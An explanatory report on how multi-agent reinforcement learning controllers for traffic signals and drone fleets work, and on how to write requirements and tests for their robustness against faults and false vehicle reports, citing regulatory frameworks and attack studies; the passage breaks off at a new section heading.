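# Assurance and robustness of multi-agent reinforcement learning in traffic signal and drone networks

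## How learning controllers run traffic signals and drone networks

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-making programs learn together, by trial and error, to raise a shared score. Researchers apply it to signals at neighbouring junctions, which must divide green time between competing streams of traffic. They also apply it to drones that must stay apart in shared airspace, and to drones that carry radio equipment and must position themselves to keep people on the ground connected. Usually, each program controls one junction or drone. It has only a partial view of the network, and its actions change the conditions that its neighbours face.

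Learning controllers are attractive because nobody has to write the control rule by hand. But the rule is stored in the weights of a neural network, where an engineer cannot simply read it, and most of the evidence on how it behaves comes from simulators. Anyone who has to make such a controller dependable, or approve one, needs to start with its inputs and outputs.

### Learning by trial and error

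Reinforcement learning runs in a loop. An *agent*, the learning decision-maker, receives an *observation* of its surroundings, takes an action, and then receives a number, the *reward*, that scores the result. The rule that maps observations to actions is the *policy*. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected sum of rewards as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less:

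$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{L}\gamma^t R_t\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $L$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, does this by estimating a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best-looking action from then on. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard correction that follows each step, which amounts to a weighted average of the old estimate and a target $y$:

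$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,y, \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)$$

The target is the reward $r$ received plus the discounted value of the best action $b$ available in the new state $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target. Since no table could list every traffic state, deep Q-learning uses a neural network to produce the values. Other methods adjust the policy directly instead of choosing actions by their values. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which does this in small bounded steps, is common in recent work on signals.

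### One decision at a junction

A *movement* is a stream of traffic from one approach road to one exit. A *phase* is a set of movements that can have a green light at the same time because their paths do not conflict. The agent chooses phases, and the signal equipment controls the individual lamps.

A hypothetical junction has four phases: north–south straight on, north–south turning, east–west straight on and east–west turning. North–south straight on is green. Detectors count 4, 2, 11 and 3 queuing cars for the four phases, and the longest waits are 5, 40, 62 and 35 seconds. The observation is these eight numbers and the current phase. The trained network might return values of −124, −131, −108 and −127 for the phases, each the negative of an estimate of discounted future queues. East–west straight on has the highest value, so the agent requests it. The equipment shows north–south amber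 (yellow in the United States), holds every approach at red briefly while the junction clears, and then gives east–west green for at least a set minimum time.

In training, the controller would now update its estimate. Suppose 12 cars are queuing at the next decision, so the reward is −12, and the best value from there is −100. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is −12 − 90 = −102. The old estimate of −108 moves a tenth of the way towards it, to −107.4.

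Song, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors*, trained agents on a simplified version of this decision in the traffic simulator SUMO. Their junctions have two phases and no turning traffic. Each agent receives the traffic density on its incoming lanes and, every 17 seconds, either keeps the current phase or switches, with 2 seconds of amber followed by 15 seconds of green. Switching wastes about 12% of the interval, so the policy has to learn from experience when a switch is worth the lost time. The reward is minus the queue length. Training took 500 runs of 10,000 simulated seconds, or nearly 58 days of traffic, and the policy is bad early in any such training, which is a good reason to train in a simulator.

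Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sim2Signal* that simulators let any phase follow any other, while real signal programs forbid many switches through minimum greens, clearance times and fixed sequences. When they imposed US signal rules on simulated junctions, some of the settings ruled out roughly 43% of phase changes. A policy trained without those rules will keep requesting phases that the signal program forbids. This is one source of the *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator runs under different conditions.

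### Several agents and one reward

The usual mathematical model for a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP:

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, \gamma \rangle$$

$I$ is the set of agents, and $S$ is the set of true states of the whole system, such as the position of every vehicle and the phase of every signal. Agent $i$ has its own actions $A_i$. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the actions of all the agents. $R$ is a single reward for the team. $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations that agent $i$ can receive, and $O$ gives their probabilities, so the model can include noisy or blind sensors. $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. Each agent must act only on the history of its own observations.

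Gross and colleagues use a narrower model, in which the agents' combined observations reveal the full state. A road network with detectors only near the stop lines does not meet that condition, because no agent observes a car halfway between two junctions.

Why not train one large agent for the whole network? The trouble is the number of joint actions, which is the product of the agents' individual choices:

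$$|A| = \prod_{i \in I} |A_i|$$

Song and colleagues simulated junctions with two choices each. Three such junctions have 2³ = 8 joint actions, and thirteen have 2¹³ = 8,192. With four phases each, the 16 signals in the largest *Sim2Signal* network would have about 4.3 billion joint actions. Giving each signal its own policy reduces this to 16 separate choices, each among four phases. However the team was trained, the rapid growth in joint actions makes testing it exhaustively impractical.

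Under *independent learning*, each agent trains on its own observations and treats the others as part of the environment. This scales well, but the environment keeps changing as the other agents learn. *Centralised training with decentralised execution* gives the training algorithm information from the whole team, often through a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of the joint situation. Developers drop the critic after training, and each agent then acts on local data. *Parameter sharing* trains one network on every agent's experience and puts a copy at each junction or in each drone. Papers differ in what they call "centralized" training. Gross and colleagues use the term for parameter sharing, while Song and colleagues reserve it for a single controller that still runs all the junctions after training.

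Learning controllers also differ in how they reward their agents. A shared reward trains every agent toward the common goal but makes it hard to tell whose action earned it, which is called the credit assignment problem. A local reward is easier to learn from but may conflict with the common goal. In the Bristol study by Song and colleagues, each separate junction agent received a reward based only on its own queue, so the agents learned alongside each other rather than strictly as a team.

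In a simulated corridor of three junctions, independent agents did only slightly worse than the central controller, which had the lowest *average travel time*, the mean time that vehicles take to cross the network. (This is not comparable with *average waiting time*, which counts only the time spent held up.) The parameter-sharing agents fell behind as east–west traffic grew, because the middle junction has a different role from the two at the ends, but an engineer can copy their shared policy to a network it never trained on. On 13 junctions spaced 700 metres apart, about 57% of eastbound vehicles drove the whole corridor without stopping. A single junction let 93% through unstopped, and 13 unrelated junctions at that rate would let about 39% through. The agents exchanged no messages and coordinated through the platoons of cars passing from one junction to the next. How far this applies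 to streets with turning traffic, pedestrians and buses is an open question.

### Two decisions in the air

For drones that must keep apart, the action is often a change of speed. Suppose two drones fly at the same height at 20 metres per second on paths that cross at right angles. Drone A is 600 metres from the crossing point, and drone B is 560 metres from it. A observes its own position and speed and those that B broadcasts. It can slow to 15 metres per second, hold its speed, or accelerate to 25. The reward includes a small penalty for delay and a large one for a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft pass closer than a set minimum distance (100 metres in this example).

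If both drones hold their speed, they pass within 28 metres of each other. If only A slows at once, the closest approach grows to 144 metres. But if B runs the same policy and slows too, both arrive later and still pass within 28 metres of each other.

Gross and colleagues call this a *coordination failure* because the agents' choices are incompatible even though each acts on its own best estimate. No part has broken and no attacker is present. Drones with identical policies can still avoid the failure because their observations differ. B is nearer the crossing, and training on a shared reward can produce the convention that the nearer drone keeps its speed. This convention works only while both drones have accurate position data.

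A drone that serves as a radio relay has a different job. It hovers between a base station and users whom the station cannot reach well, and passes their data along. The observation might hold the drone's position, the signal strength on each link, the users' demand and the remaining battery charge; the action is a short move in some direction, or none. The reward is typically the data delivered, less a charge for energy. A link of bandwidth $W$ carries at most

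$$C = W \log_2(1+\mathrm{SNR})$$

where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise, and the weaker of the two links caps what the relay can pass on. Suppose the user is 2 kilometres from the station and the drone hangs 500 metres out. In open air, received power falls with the square of distance, so at equal transmit power the long link gets a ninth of the power of the short one. If the drone moves to the midpoint, power on the weaker link rises by a factor of 2.25. One drone could find that spot with a simple formula. The learning problem becomes hard when users move, buildings block signals, and several relays must spread out instead of all settling over the same crowd and interfering with one another.

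### Fixed-time, actuated and max-pressure control

A reported gain means little without knowing which controller the learner replaced. *Fixed-time* control follows a stored plan regardless of traffic. *Vehicle-actuated* control uses detectors and hand-written rules to extend a green while cars keep arriving and end it when arrivals stop. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) identifies actuated control as the prevailing practice in the field and criticizes researchers for often comparing their learners only with fixed-time plans. The criticism is fair because a fixed-time plan is easier to outperform.

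Some studies use the harder baseline, actuated control. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports that a PPO controller beat both fixed-time and actuated control at one simulated junction with real demand profiles. In *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (2024), Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues simulated a corridor in Coral Gables, Florida, with several agents. Delay per mile was 4.9% to 19.9% lower than under actuated control, depending on the time of day. "Real-world" in the title refers to the traffic data used to calibrate the model.

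*Max-pressure* control, which the engineer Pravin Varaiya set out in 2013, needs no training. For each phase $p$ it adds up, over the movements that the phase serves, the queue on the incoming road minus the queue on the road that the cars would enter. In its simplest form:

$$P(p) = \sum_{(i,j) \in p} (x_i - x_j)$$

The phase with the highest pressure gets the green. Say 8 cars wait northbound with 6 queuing on the road ahead of them, and 7 wait southbound with 5 ahead. The north–south pressure is (8 − 6) + (7 − 5) = 4. Eastbound, 5 cars wait with none ahead, and westbound, 4 wait with 1 ahead, so the east–west pressure is (5 − 0) + (4 − 1) = 8. East–west gets the green, although fewer cars are waiting there, because the roads ahead of them have shorter queues. Varaiya's full version also weights each movement by how fast it can discharge and by the proportions of traffic that turn.

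In an idealised model with unlimited room for queues, Varaiya proved that max-pressure keeps queues bounded whenever any controller could. But Song and colleagues found that their learned controllers kept queues stable over a substantially larger range of demand than max-pressure did. Both results can hold because the simulated corridor has roads of finite length, loses time to amber at every switch, and allows decisions only every 17 seconds. Their comparison is also more careful than most, because they compared travel times only at demands that all the learned controllers could serve. Beyond a controller's capacity, queues grow without limit and the average travel time depends mainly on how long the simulation runs.

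Max-pressure also ignores cars that have yet to arrive. *FutureLight* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two vehicles are waiting north–south and one west–east, with four more west–east vehicles due within about 30 seconds. The current counts favour north–south, but west–east is the better choice. *FutureLight* therefore gives the learner arrivals predicted from navigation data, which may well help but also adds another input that can be wrong.

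### Robustness, security and assurance

*Robustness* means that performance holds under unintended disturbances, such as a dead detector, a closed lane or a gust of wind. *Security* means that it holds against an adversary, such as someone who sends false *vehicle reports*, the messages connected vehicles send to roadside equipment with their position or speed. A robust controller is not necessarily secure, because random errors partly cancel out, while an adversary can choose the error that does the most harm.

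*Assurance* is justified confidence in both. It depends on the evidence people have, so a controller can be robust without anyone having good grounds to believe it is. Assurance must also cover failures that happen without a disturbance or an attack, as when the two drones both slow down. Gross and colleagues observe that researchers have concentrated on testing cooperative learners with perturbed observations and actions, and have largely neglected failures of this kind.

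Papers use "robustness" in narrower senses. Song and colleagues apply it to demand levels outside the training set. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* bases its claim of robustness on several simulated scenarios at one junction. Both uses are legitimate, but neither covers what happens when a camera fails.

### What runs on the street in 2026

Cities now run a lot of signal control labelled as AI, much of which may have little to do with reinforcement learning. In Beijing's Haidian district, a system from the company ZKBRAIN covers 19 junctions, and neither of the two accounts cited here mentions reinforcement learning. Gong (2026), in *AI Agent Makes Traffic Lights Smarter*, reports that the system can generate 200 timing plans within 50 seconds and extends green lights by 1 to 15 seconds in congestion. People's Daily Online's *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入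 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (2026) attributes the plans to a large AI model and reports that speeds rose by about 21% and a congestion index fell by about 19% at 13 of the junctions.

Beijing's Chaoyang district has used an AI traffic-signal system at 62 junctions since June. According to Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026), it consists of five "agents", for coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation, which draw on navigation data, roadside video and road-network data. These are modules that divide up one workflow, not agents in the sense used above, where each junction has its own learner. Off-peak, a round trip on Chaoyang Road past 58 signals now involves seven or eight stops, down from eighteen or nineteen, and delay at the main junctions fell by more than 15% on average.

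The mapping company Amap launched another system in November at nearly 100 Beijing junctions. According to Beijing Daily's *“车等灯”变“灯看车” “云控红绿灯”落地近百个路口* (2026), it estimates traffic from navigation users, without new cameras, and sends timing suggestions to the traffic police. Average stopped time fell by 19.4%. Shanghai had a "traffic congestion management model" at 360 junctions in January and planned to reach 1,800 by the end of October, according to Shanghai Observer's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). Police there said the model learned from officers and signal experts, which sounds closer to learning from human knowledge than to trial and error. Neither article mentions reinforcement learning. Any of these systems could still use it, but we can't count them as evidence for it.

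The clearest example of reinforcement learning in deployed traffic signals is in Britain, where VivaCity, a maker of traffic sensors, says its Smart Junctions system in Greater Manchester relies on the method. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local digital programme, describes four years of trials at 15 Manchester junctions and later trials in Cambridge and Peterborough. It reports that journey times fell by 23% at one Salford junction in 2021, but does not specify the baseline. The Cambridge trial compared the system with a freshly recalibrated MOVA, a well-established British actuated system. Journey times for motor traffic were similar, and the reported benefit was better detection of pedestrians and cyclists. I would give the Cambridge result more weight because the baseline was good. Smart Junctions makes short-term decisions at the junction, and regional optimisation is still a future aim,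 so these trials are not evidence about how cooperating controllers perform.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning has been used on real roads in a related field. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes agents that set speed limits on a motorway. It reports that most earlier field experiments with reinforcement learning in transport involved automated vehicles. The largest of these was a November 2022 test with 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 in Nashville.

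The street figures cannot be used to rank the systems, because they variously measure speed, stops, delay, stopped time and journey time, mostly before and after a change, and come largely from the operators and suppliers themselves. They do show that software now adjusts signals at hundreds of junctions using live data, which fixed-time plans never depended on. The Beijing News' *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026) warned that the Chaoyang system relies heavily on sensors and network links, and called for a plan that lets staff return quickly to conventional control when equipment fails, the weather turns extreme or the network goes down.

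## Setting requirements and choosing the threats to test

The Beijing News asked for a quick return to conventional control when equipment fails. This is a starting point for a requirement, but it can't be tested until someone specifies which equipment it covers, how quick the return must be, and what the junction returns to. Broad definitions are also hard to test. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as the ability to "maintain stable and efficient performance under dynamic, uncertain, and adversarial conditions". This describes the goal well enough, but two engineers could watch the same simulation and disagree about whether the controller met it.

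A testable requirement specifies a condition, a measure and a limit. For example, when any two detectors on the corridor are sending no data, no vehicle may wait longer than 180 seconds. The controller fails this requirement if even one vehicle waits 181 seconds under that condition.

### Hazards and service losses

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead directly to death or injury, such as conflicting greens, two aircraft on a collision course, or a drone that has lost its command link. A *service loss* is a drop in the system's performance, such as longer delays, a side street that hardly ever gets a green, or a neighbourhood that loses phone coverage because a relay drone has moved away.

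Delay and hazards need different kinds of limit. A traffic engineer may reasonably accept ten more seconds of delay on one road to save twenty on another, but should not accept a conflicting green in exchange for anything. A reward function allows that exchange. Suppose a developer deducts 1 point from a drone's reward for each second of delay and 1,000 points for a collision. A manoeuvre that saves 2 seconds and adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of collision gains 2 points and loses 1 on average, so a well-trained policy will choose it. A larger penalty makes such trade-offs rarer but does not rule them out, so limits on hazards have to hold whatever the reward is.

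Service losses can become safety hazards. A long traffic queue becomes dangerous when it extends back over a railway crossing, and a relay drone outage may cut off an ambulance crew's communications.

For both kinds, the choice of measure matters as much as the limit, because an average can hide serious harm to a few. Suppose a junction serves 800 vehicles an hour on a main road and 100 on a side street, and the mean wait on each is 20 seconds. A new policy cuts the main-road wait to 12 seconds and raises the side-street wait to 84. The average over all 900 vehicles is still 20 seconds. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) found a similarly uneven effect at one simulated junction with one agent. False reports from one approach barely changed the wait there but more than quadrupled it on the other three. The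 overall average also rose, but it did not show which approaches had the longer waits.

Averages can also leave out the worst-affected people. If a simulator records a travel time only when a trip ends, the average excludes cars still stuck at the end of the run.

Averages can hide the worst case even more with drones than with traffic signals. Ten drones form 45 pairs. If 44 pairs never come closer than 500 metres and one pair passes at 20 metres, the mean closest approach is still at least 489 metres, which looks safe. The useful measures are the smallest separation between any two drones and, for signals, the longest wait on each approach road.

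### How transport agencies write requirements for adaptive signals

In the United States, federal rules require a systems engineering analysis for any traffic technology that an agency deploys with federal money. To help agencies with this analysis, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) published a set of templates in 2012, *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems*. *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Central Traffic Signal Systems* (Brummond, Murillo and Ice, 2019) is a broader edition that incorporates the 2012 templates. It is labelled "draft final" and is guidance rather than a standard. Over 100 adaptive systems have gone into service in the country since 2010, and FHWA reports that a significant number of the purchases followed the model documents.

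The 2012 sample requirements are sentences with blanks for the agency to fill. The system "shall not" hold a phase for longer than a maximum or shorter than a minimum that the agency sets. It must detect phases that repeatedly end with vehicles still waiting, which identifies approaches that get too little green time and that a network average would miss. It must leave adaptive control when a named detector or communications link fails, or when the number of failed detectors passes a set value. It must send an alarm within "XX minutes" of detecting a communications failure.

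Brummond and colleagues add that each requirement should make a single statement, without "and", "but" or "except", and should trace back to a need and forward to a test case. "The corridor shall fall back safely and promptly" makes two statements, so a tester could not record a clear result if the change-over were safe but slow. It becomes two requirements: the junction leaves learned control within 10 seconds of the second detector failure, and no green during the change-over is shorter than its minimum.

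Each requirement also needs a method of verification. In a *demonstration*, the system shows the behaviour by itself, while a *test* needs outside equipment. *Analysis* uses logic or mathematics, and *inspection* relies on looking. Nobody can verify every combination of events, so Brummond and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that anything important enough to write down as a requirement should be checked at least once.

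These documents are a good starting point for a learning controller, but they have gaps. They are meant for agencies choosing among existing products, and both editions warn that new software needs more detail. A policy that a supplier retrains for each city looks more like new software than an existing product. The samples in the 2019 edition also mostly cover what the system does. The 2012 FHWA guidance lists further categories for performance, reliability and safety, which are the ones a learning controller needs most. The sample fallback rules respond to equipment that fails or stops communicating. A false vehicle report that arrives on time in the correct format would trigger none of them, so the agency has to write its own requirement for handling false reports.

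### How SORA grades a drone operation

Drone regulators first assess the flight rather than the controller. Their main method in Europe is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The current version is 2.5, published as JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted it in September 2025, and its text appears in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). Traficom, the Finnish regulator, notes in *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology* (2026) that the decision behind version 2.0 also remains valid, so readers of a SORA assessment should check which version the operator used.

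The method has fixed safety targets for people not involved in the flight. On the ground, the target is fewer than one death per million flight hours. In the air, it is fewer than one collision per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly keep their aircraft apart themselves, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control does this.

The operator first finds a *ground risk class* from the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people per square kilometre below it. The most crowded segment of the route sets the class, even if the rest crosses empty fields. An *air risk class*, from a to d, reflects how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft. Precautions can lower either class. Each class corresponds to a level from I to VI, and the higher of the two levels is the *specific assurance and integrity level* (SAIL). Ground classes up to 2 correspond to level I, and classes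 3 to 7 correspond to levels II to VI in order. Air classes a, b, c and d correspond to levels I, II, IV and VI.

A delivery drone 1.8 metres across with a top speed of 30 metres per second has a ground class of 6 over a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. The class drops by one because most residents are indoors and the drone could not break through a roof. A well-evidenced parachute lowers it by another one, to 4. The SAIL is then III in air class b and IV in air class c. If the route also crossed a city centre with up to 50,000 people per square kilometre, and the same reductions applied there, the final ground class would be 5 and the SAIL would be IV in either air class.

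The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which range from maintenance to human error, and what evidence it must provide. EASA uses "robustness" in a special sense here, to mean the lower of *integrity*, how much a precaution reduces the risk, and *assurance*, how certain that reduction is. For example, an excellent parachute has low robustness if the only evidence for it is the operator's own declaration.

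EASA calls an operation out of control when its outcome "highly relies on providence" or when no contingency procedure can handle the situation. A drone that loses its command link and lands by a prepared procedure is in an abnormal situation but still under control. The requirement to test therefore covers what the drone does after the link fails.

Nobody can verify the overall targets by flying and waiting. If failures are independent and each hour carries a chance $p$ of one, the number of failure-free hours $n$ needed to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$ is

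$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Supporting a rate below one death per million flight hours takes about 3 million hours without a death, or about 34 years of non-stop flight by ten drones. Testers therefore have to measure more frequent events that come before a death, such as near mid-air collisions in simulated encounters. Three thousand random encounters without a near mid-air collision support a rate below 1 in 1,000 encounters, if the encounters resemble those on the real route.

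SORA's largest gap for a team of learning drones is its scope. Version 2.5 covers collisions with crewed aircraft but leaves collisions between drones to a future revision. EASA expects an operator with several drones in the air to have its own way of keeping them apart, and recommends checking for common failures when drones fly in relation to one another. Security is also outside the method, although a national authority may consider it separately. A fleet can therefore receive a low SAIL even though the assessment doesn't cover collisions between its drones, which a learned separation controller is meant to prevent, or the attacks that might cause them.

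### Channels for faults and attacks

A *threat model* specifies who or what might disturb the controller, through which channel, and with what knowledge and control. *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ilahi, Usama and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks by the part of the learning process they target: state, action, reward or model. An engineer needs a finer division, because a false "state" might come from a wire in the road or from a passing car, and different people have access to each. Most channels can also fail without an attacker, so the same list can be used to test for both attacks and faults.

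| Channel | What an attacker must know | What an attacker must control | Similar trouble without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | Which lane each one covers | The detector or its link; can add or cancel vehicles | Dead or stuck detector |
| Vehicle reports | Traffic on one approach, or nothing at all | Credentials that the roadside equipment accepts; can add vehicles but not remove real ones | Position errors, few equipped cars |
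| Messages between agents | How the receiver uses them | The link or the sender | Late, lost or outdated messages |
| Satellite positioning | The target's motion, for a believable false track; little, for jamming | A transmitter within range | Blocked or reflected signals |
| Radio links | The frequencies in use | Enough transmitted power at the receiver | Interference, hills, buildings |
| Training data and reward | How the developer collects data and scores results | Write access before or during training | Unrepresentative traffic, a badly chosen reward |
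| Compromised agent | How teammates react, for the greatest effect | One member's actions, messages or both | A failed motor, a junction stuck on one phase |

Incidents such as a blocked lane belong in the model too, even though they don't pass through a data channel. Nguyen and colleagues specify each incident in their simulator by its road, position, blocked lanes, start time and duration, and let drivers learn of it and change route. A requirement can describe incidents with the same five values.

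Small details of a channel can determine whether an attack is possible. Saleh and colleagues assume that their attacker controls the combined report for a whole approach, through either one compromised reporting device or a transmitter that uses several false identities. They do not claim that one properly identified car could pose as ten. An agency can therefore ask its supplier how many vehicles a single credential can add to the count. Digital signatures are not a sufficient safeguard, because they identify the credential behind a report but do not show whether the report is true.

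When agents share parameters, an attacker who finds a weakness in one agent's policy has found it in every agent's policy.

### Knowledge, budgets and realizable attacks

A *white-box* attacker can read the policy's weights and calculate which change in the input would do the most harm. A *black-box* attacker has no access to the weights but may still be able to watch what the controller does. In Saleh and colleagues' study, the attacker observed one approach to the intersection and the signal phases, and trained a substitute network to predict the controller's choices. The substitute predicted them correctly 79% of the time, compared with 99% for one trained on all the controller's inputs.

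The *perturbation budget* limits how far the attacker may change the data. If the true observation is $o$ and the controller receives $o + \delta$, a common budget is

$$|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every input } i$$

This budget bounds each input separately. Saleh and colleagues divide queue lengths by 40 before the controller receives them, so $\varepsilon = 0.25$ means 10 vehicles per lane, and an attacker can invent up to 20 on the two-lane approach. The budget also doesn't limit how often the attacker acts. In their comparison of attack methods with the same $\varepsilon$, one altered about 4% of decisions and the others altered at least 76%.

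A *realizable* attack must also be possible in the physical system. Their attacker can add vehicles to the two queues on one approach, so $\delta_i \ge 0$ for those two inputs and $\delta_i = 0$ for the other 14. Of the seven earlier attacks they list, six did not need the controller's weights, but only four used changes that someone could make in the field.

Limiting the attacker to realizable changes made far more difference than limiting its knowledge of the model. With a ten-vehicle budget, a white-box attacker who could change every input in either direction raised the average waiting time from about 5 seconds to 56. When restricted to realizable changes, the same kind of attacker raised it to 17 seconds, and the black-box attacker raised it to 16. These results come from one agent at one simulated junction, and the narrow choice of changes left little room for extra knowledge to help.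 They are still a good reason not to count the secrecy of the weights as a protection.

A tester who reported only the 56-second figure would have overstated the danger from false vehicle reports more than threefold. A developer might then spend months defending against the removal of cars from the data, which this attacker cannot do, or an agency might reject a usable controller.

Unrealizable tests can also make a controller look safer than it is. Researchers often take their perturbation budgets from image recognition, where tiny changes to every pixel can fool a classifier. With the scaling above, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is 0.4 of a vehicle. A controller could pass that test on all 16 inputs and still fail when someone adds ten vehicles to one lane. For drones, a tester who makes reported positions jump at random may find that a simple speed check rejects every jump, and so never try a slow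 drift that the check would miss.

Testers should have white-box access but make only realizable changes. They should draw ordinary faults at random, in realistic proportions, but search for the worst attack. The 3,000-encounter calculation applies only to the random cases. A search that finds no attack is weaker evidence, since a better search might have found one.

### An example for a corridor and a delivery route

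The hypothetical corridor has four junctions, each with four approaches, four phases and one detector per approach. Its agents also receive vehicle reports and exchange queue lengths. The delivery route uses ten of the drones described above, with a learned controller to keep them apart. The limits are illustrative; a real agency would take them from its own signal plans, its airspace approval and the performance of its current controller.

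The table has no row for training data or reward. The main protection for both is control over who can change them, because a tester may never come across the trigger for a backdoor (harmful behaviour planted during training).

| What goes wrong | Channel and condition | Measure | Limit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: conflicting greens (hazard) | Compromised agent requests any phase at any time | Conflicting greens shown | 0 | Bench rig with real signal equipment: each of the 12 phase changes at each junction, requested 1 to 60 seconds into a phase |
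| Corridor: traffic released while people are crossing (hazard) | False messages from a neighbouring agent | Shortest pedestrian clearance time | No less than in the signal plan | Bench rig: false messages during every pedestrian phase |
| Corridor: starved approach (service loss) | Vehicle reports: up to 10 false vehicles per lane on one approach | Longest wait on each of the 16 approaches | 180 seconds | Simulation: white-box search for the worst realizable reports, from each approach in turn |
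| Corridor: slow fallback (service loss) | Any 2 of the 16 detectors silent | Time until actuated control takes over | 10 seconds | Simulation of all 120 pairs, with a sample repeated on the bench rig |
| Drones: near mid-air collision without an attack (hazard) | None: accurate data, incompatible choices | Closest approach of any of the 45 pairs | 100 metres | Simulation: 3,000 random encounters with no failure |
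| Drones: near mid-air collision under attack (hazard) | Satellite positioning: one drone's position drifts by up to 50 metres | Closest true approach of any pair | 100 metres | Simulation: search for the worst drift, with the worst cases replayed on flight hardware |
| Drones: lost command link (hazard) | Radio link: no commands for the rest of the flight | Distance flown outside the approved volume | 0 metres | Flight test over closed ground: link cut at 20 points along a copy of the route |
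| Drones: one member disrupts the others (hazard) | Compromised agent flies any path its motors allow | Closest approach among the 36 pairs of unaffected drones | 100 metres | Simulation: search for the most disruptive path |
| Drones: one district loses its deliveries (service loss) | Radio links: interference over one district | Share of parcels more than 15 minutes late, by district | 5% | Simulation: one month of orders, with interference over each district in turn |

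## Testing signals against false vehicle reports

Research on false vehicle reports began with signal controllers that do not learn. One of these, I-SIG, was sponsored by the US Department of Transportation and plans green times from the positions and speeds that connected vehicles broadcast. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, it cut total delay by 26.6%. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) simulated one vehicle that had valid credentials but lied about its position and speed. In the worst case, it raised total delay by 68.1%. Total delay was then about 23.4% higher than it would have been without I-SIG (0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.234).

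One vehicle could do this because I-SIG's roadside computer has only a few seconds to produce a plan, so it looks just one signal cycle ahead and tries first to leave as few vehicles unserved as possible. If a false vehicle appears to be arriving late, the system holds a green for it while everyone else waits. More computing power would solve this, but only once nearly all vehicles are connected. Until then, I-SIG uses data from connected vehicles to estimate where the unconnected ones are, and one false vehicle can distort that estimate.

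Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who could study the control software. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021) assumed one who had only the public broadcasts and used them to learn to predict I-SIG's timings. At one simulated junction, one false vehicle at each planning step raised total delay by 19%, and several raised it by 23%. An engineer can find and rewrite a faulty planning rule like I-SIG's, but evidence of how a learned policy handles false reports has to come from tests.

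*Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles* (Qu, Tang and Ma, 2021) describes an early test of false vehicle reports against cooperating signals. In a simulation of Monaco, 30 signals controlled by reinforcement learning exchanged information with their neighbours, and 30 of the 493 vehicles colluded. Each colluder could pose as up to ten vehicles, and the group learned when to do so by trial and error. The colluders' average waiting time fell from 15.3 seconds to 1.2, while everyone else's rose from 25.3 to 40.9. In total, other drivers lost about 17 seconds for each second the colluders saved.

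Training the colluders added little to the harm. Other drivers waited 40.9 seconds with trained colluders and 37.6 seconds when every colluder always claimed to be ten vehicles, a small difference compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 13 seconds). This weakens one of the defences that Qu and colleagues suggest, which is to update the signals' policy often so that attackers must keep relearning it, because an attacker who always claims ten vehicles has nothing to relearn.

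*Reinforcement Learning based Cyberattack Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller* (Irfan, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) tests a learning attacker against a signal that follows a fixed, hand-written rule, giving green to the movement with the longest average wait. Its most useful lesson for testers is that a false vehicle inserted into the SUMO simulator brakes for red lights and holds up the real cars behind it, although in a real attack it would exist only as messages. Irfan and colleagues therefore deleted any false vehicle that braked harder than about 1 metre per second squared. When they ran an older attack method without this step, waits on the straight-on lanes were longer, and they point out that real cars stuck behind false ones would add to those waits. A cleaner test would leave the simulated road alone and change only the numbers that the controller receives.

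### One junction in Cologne

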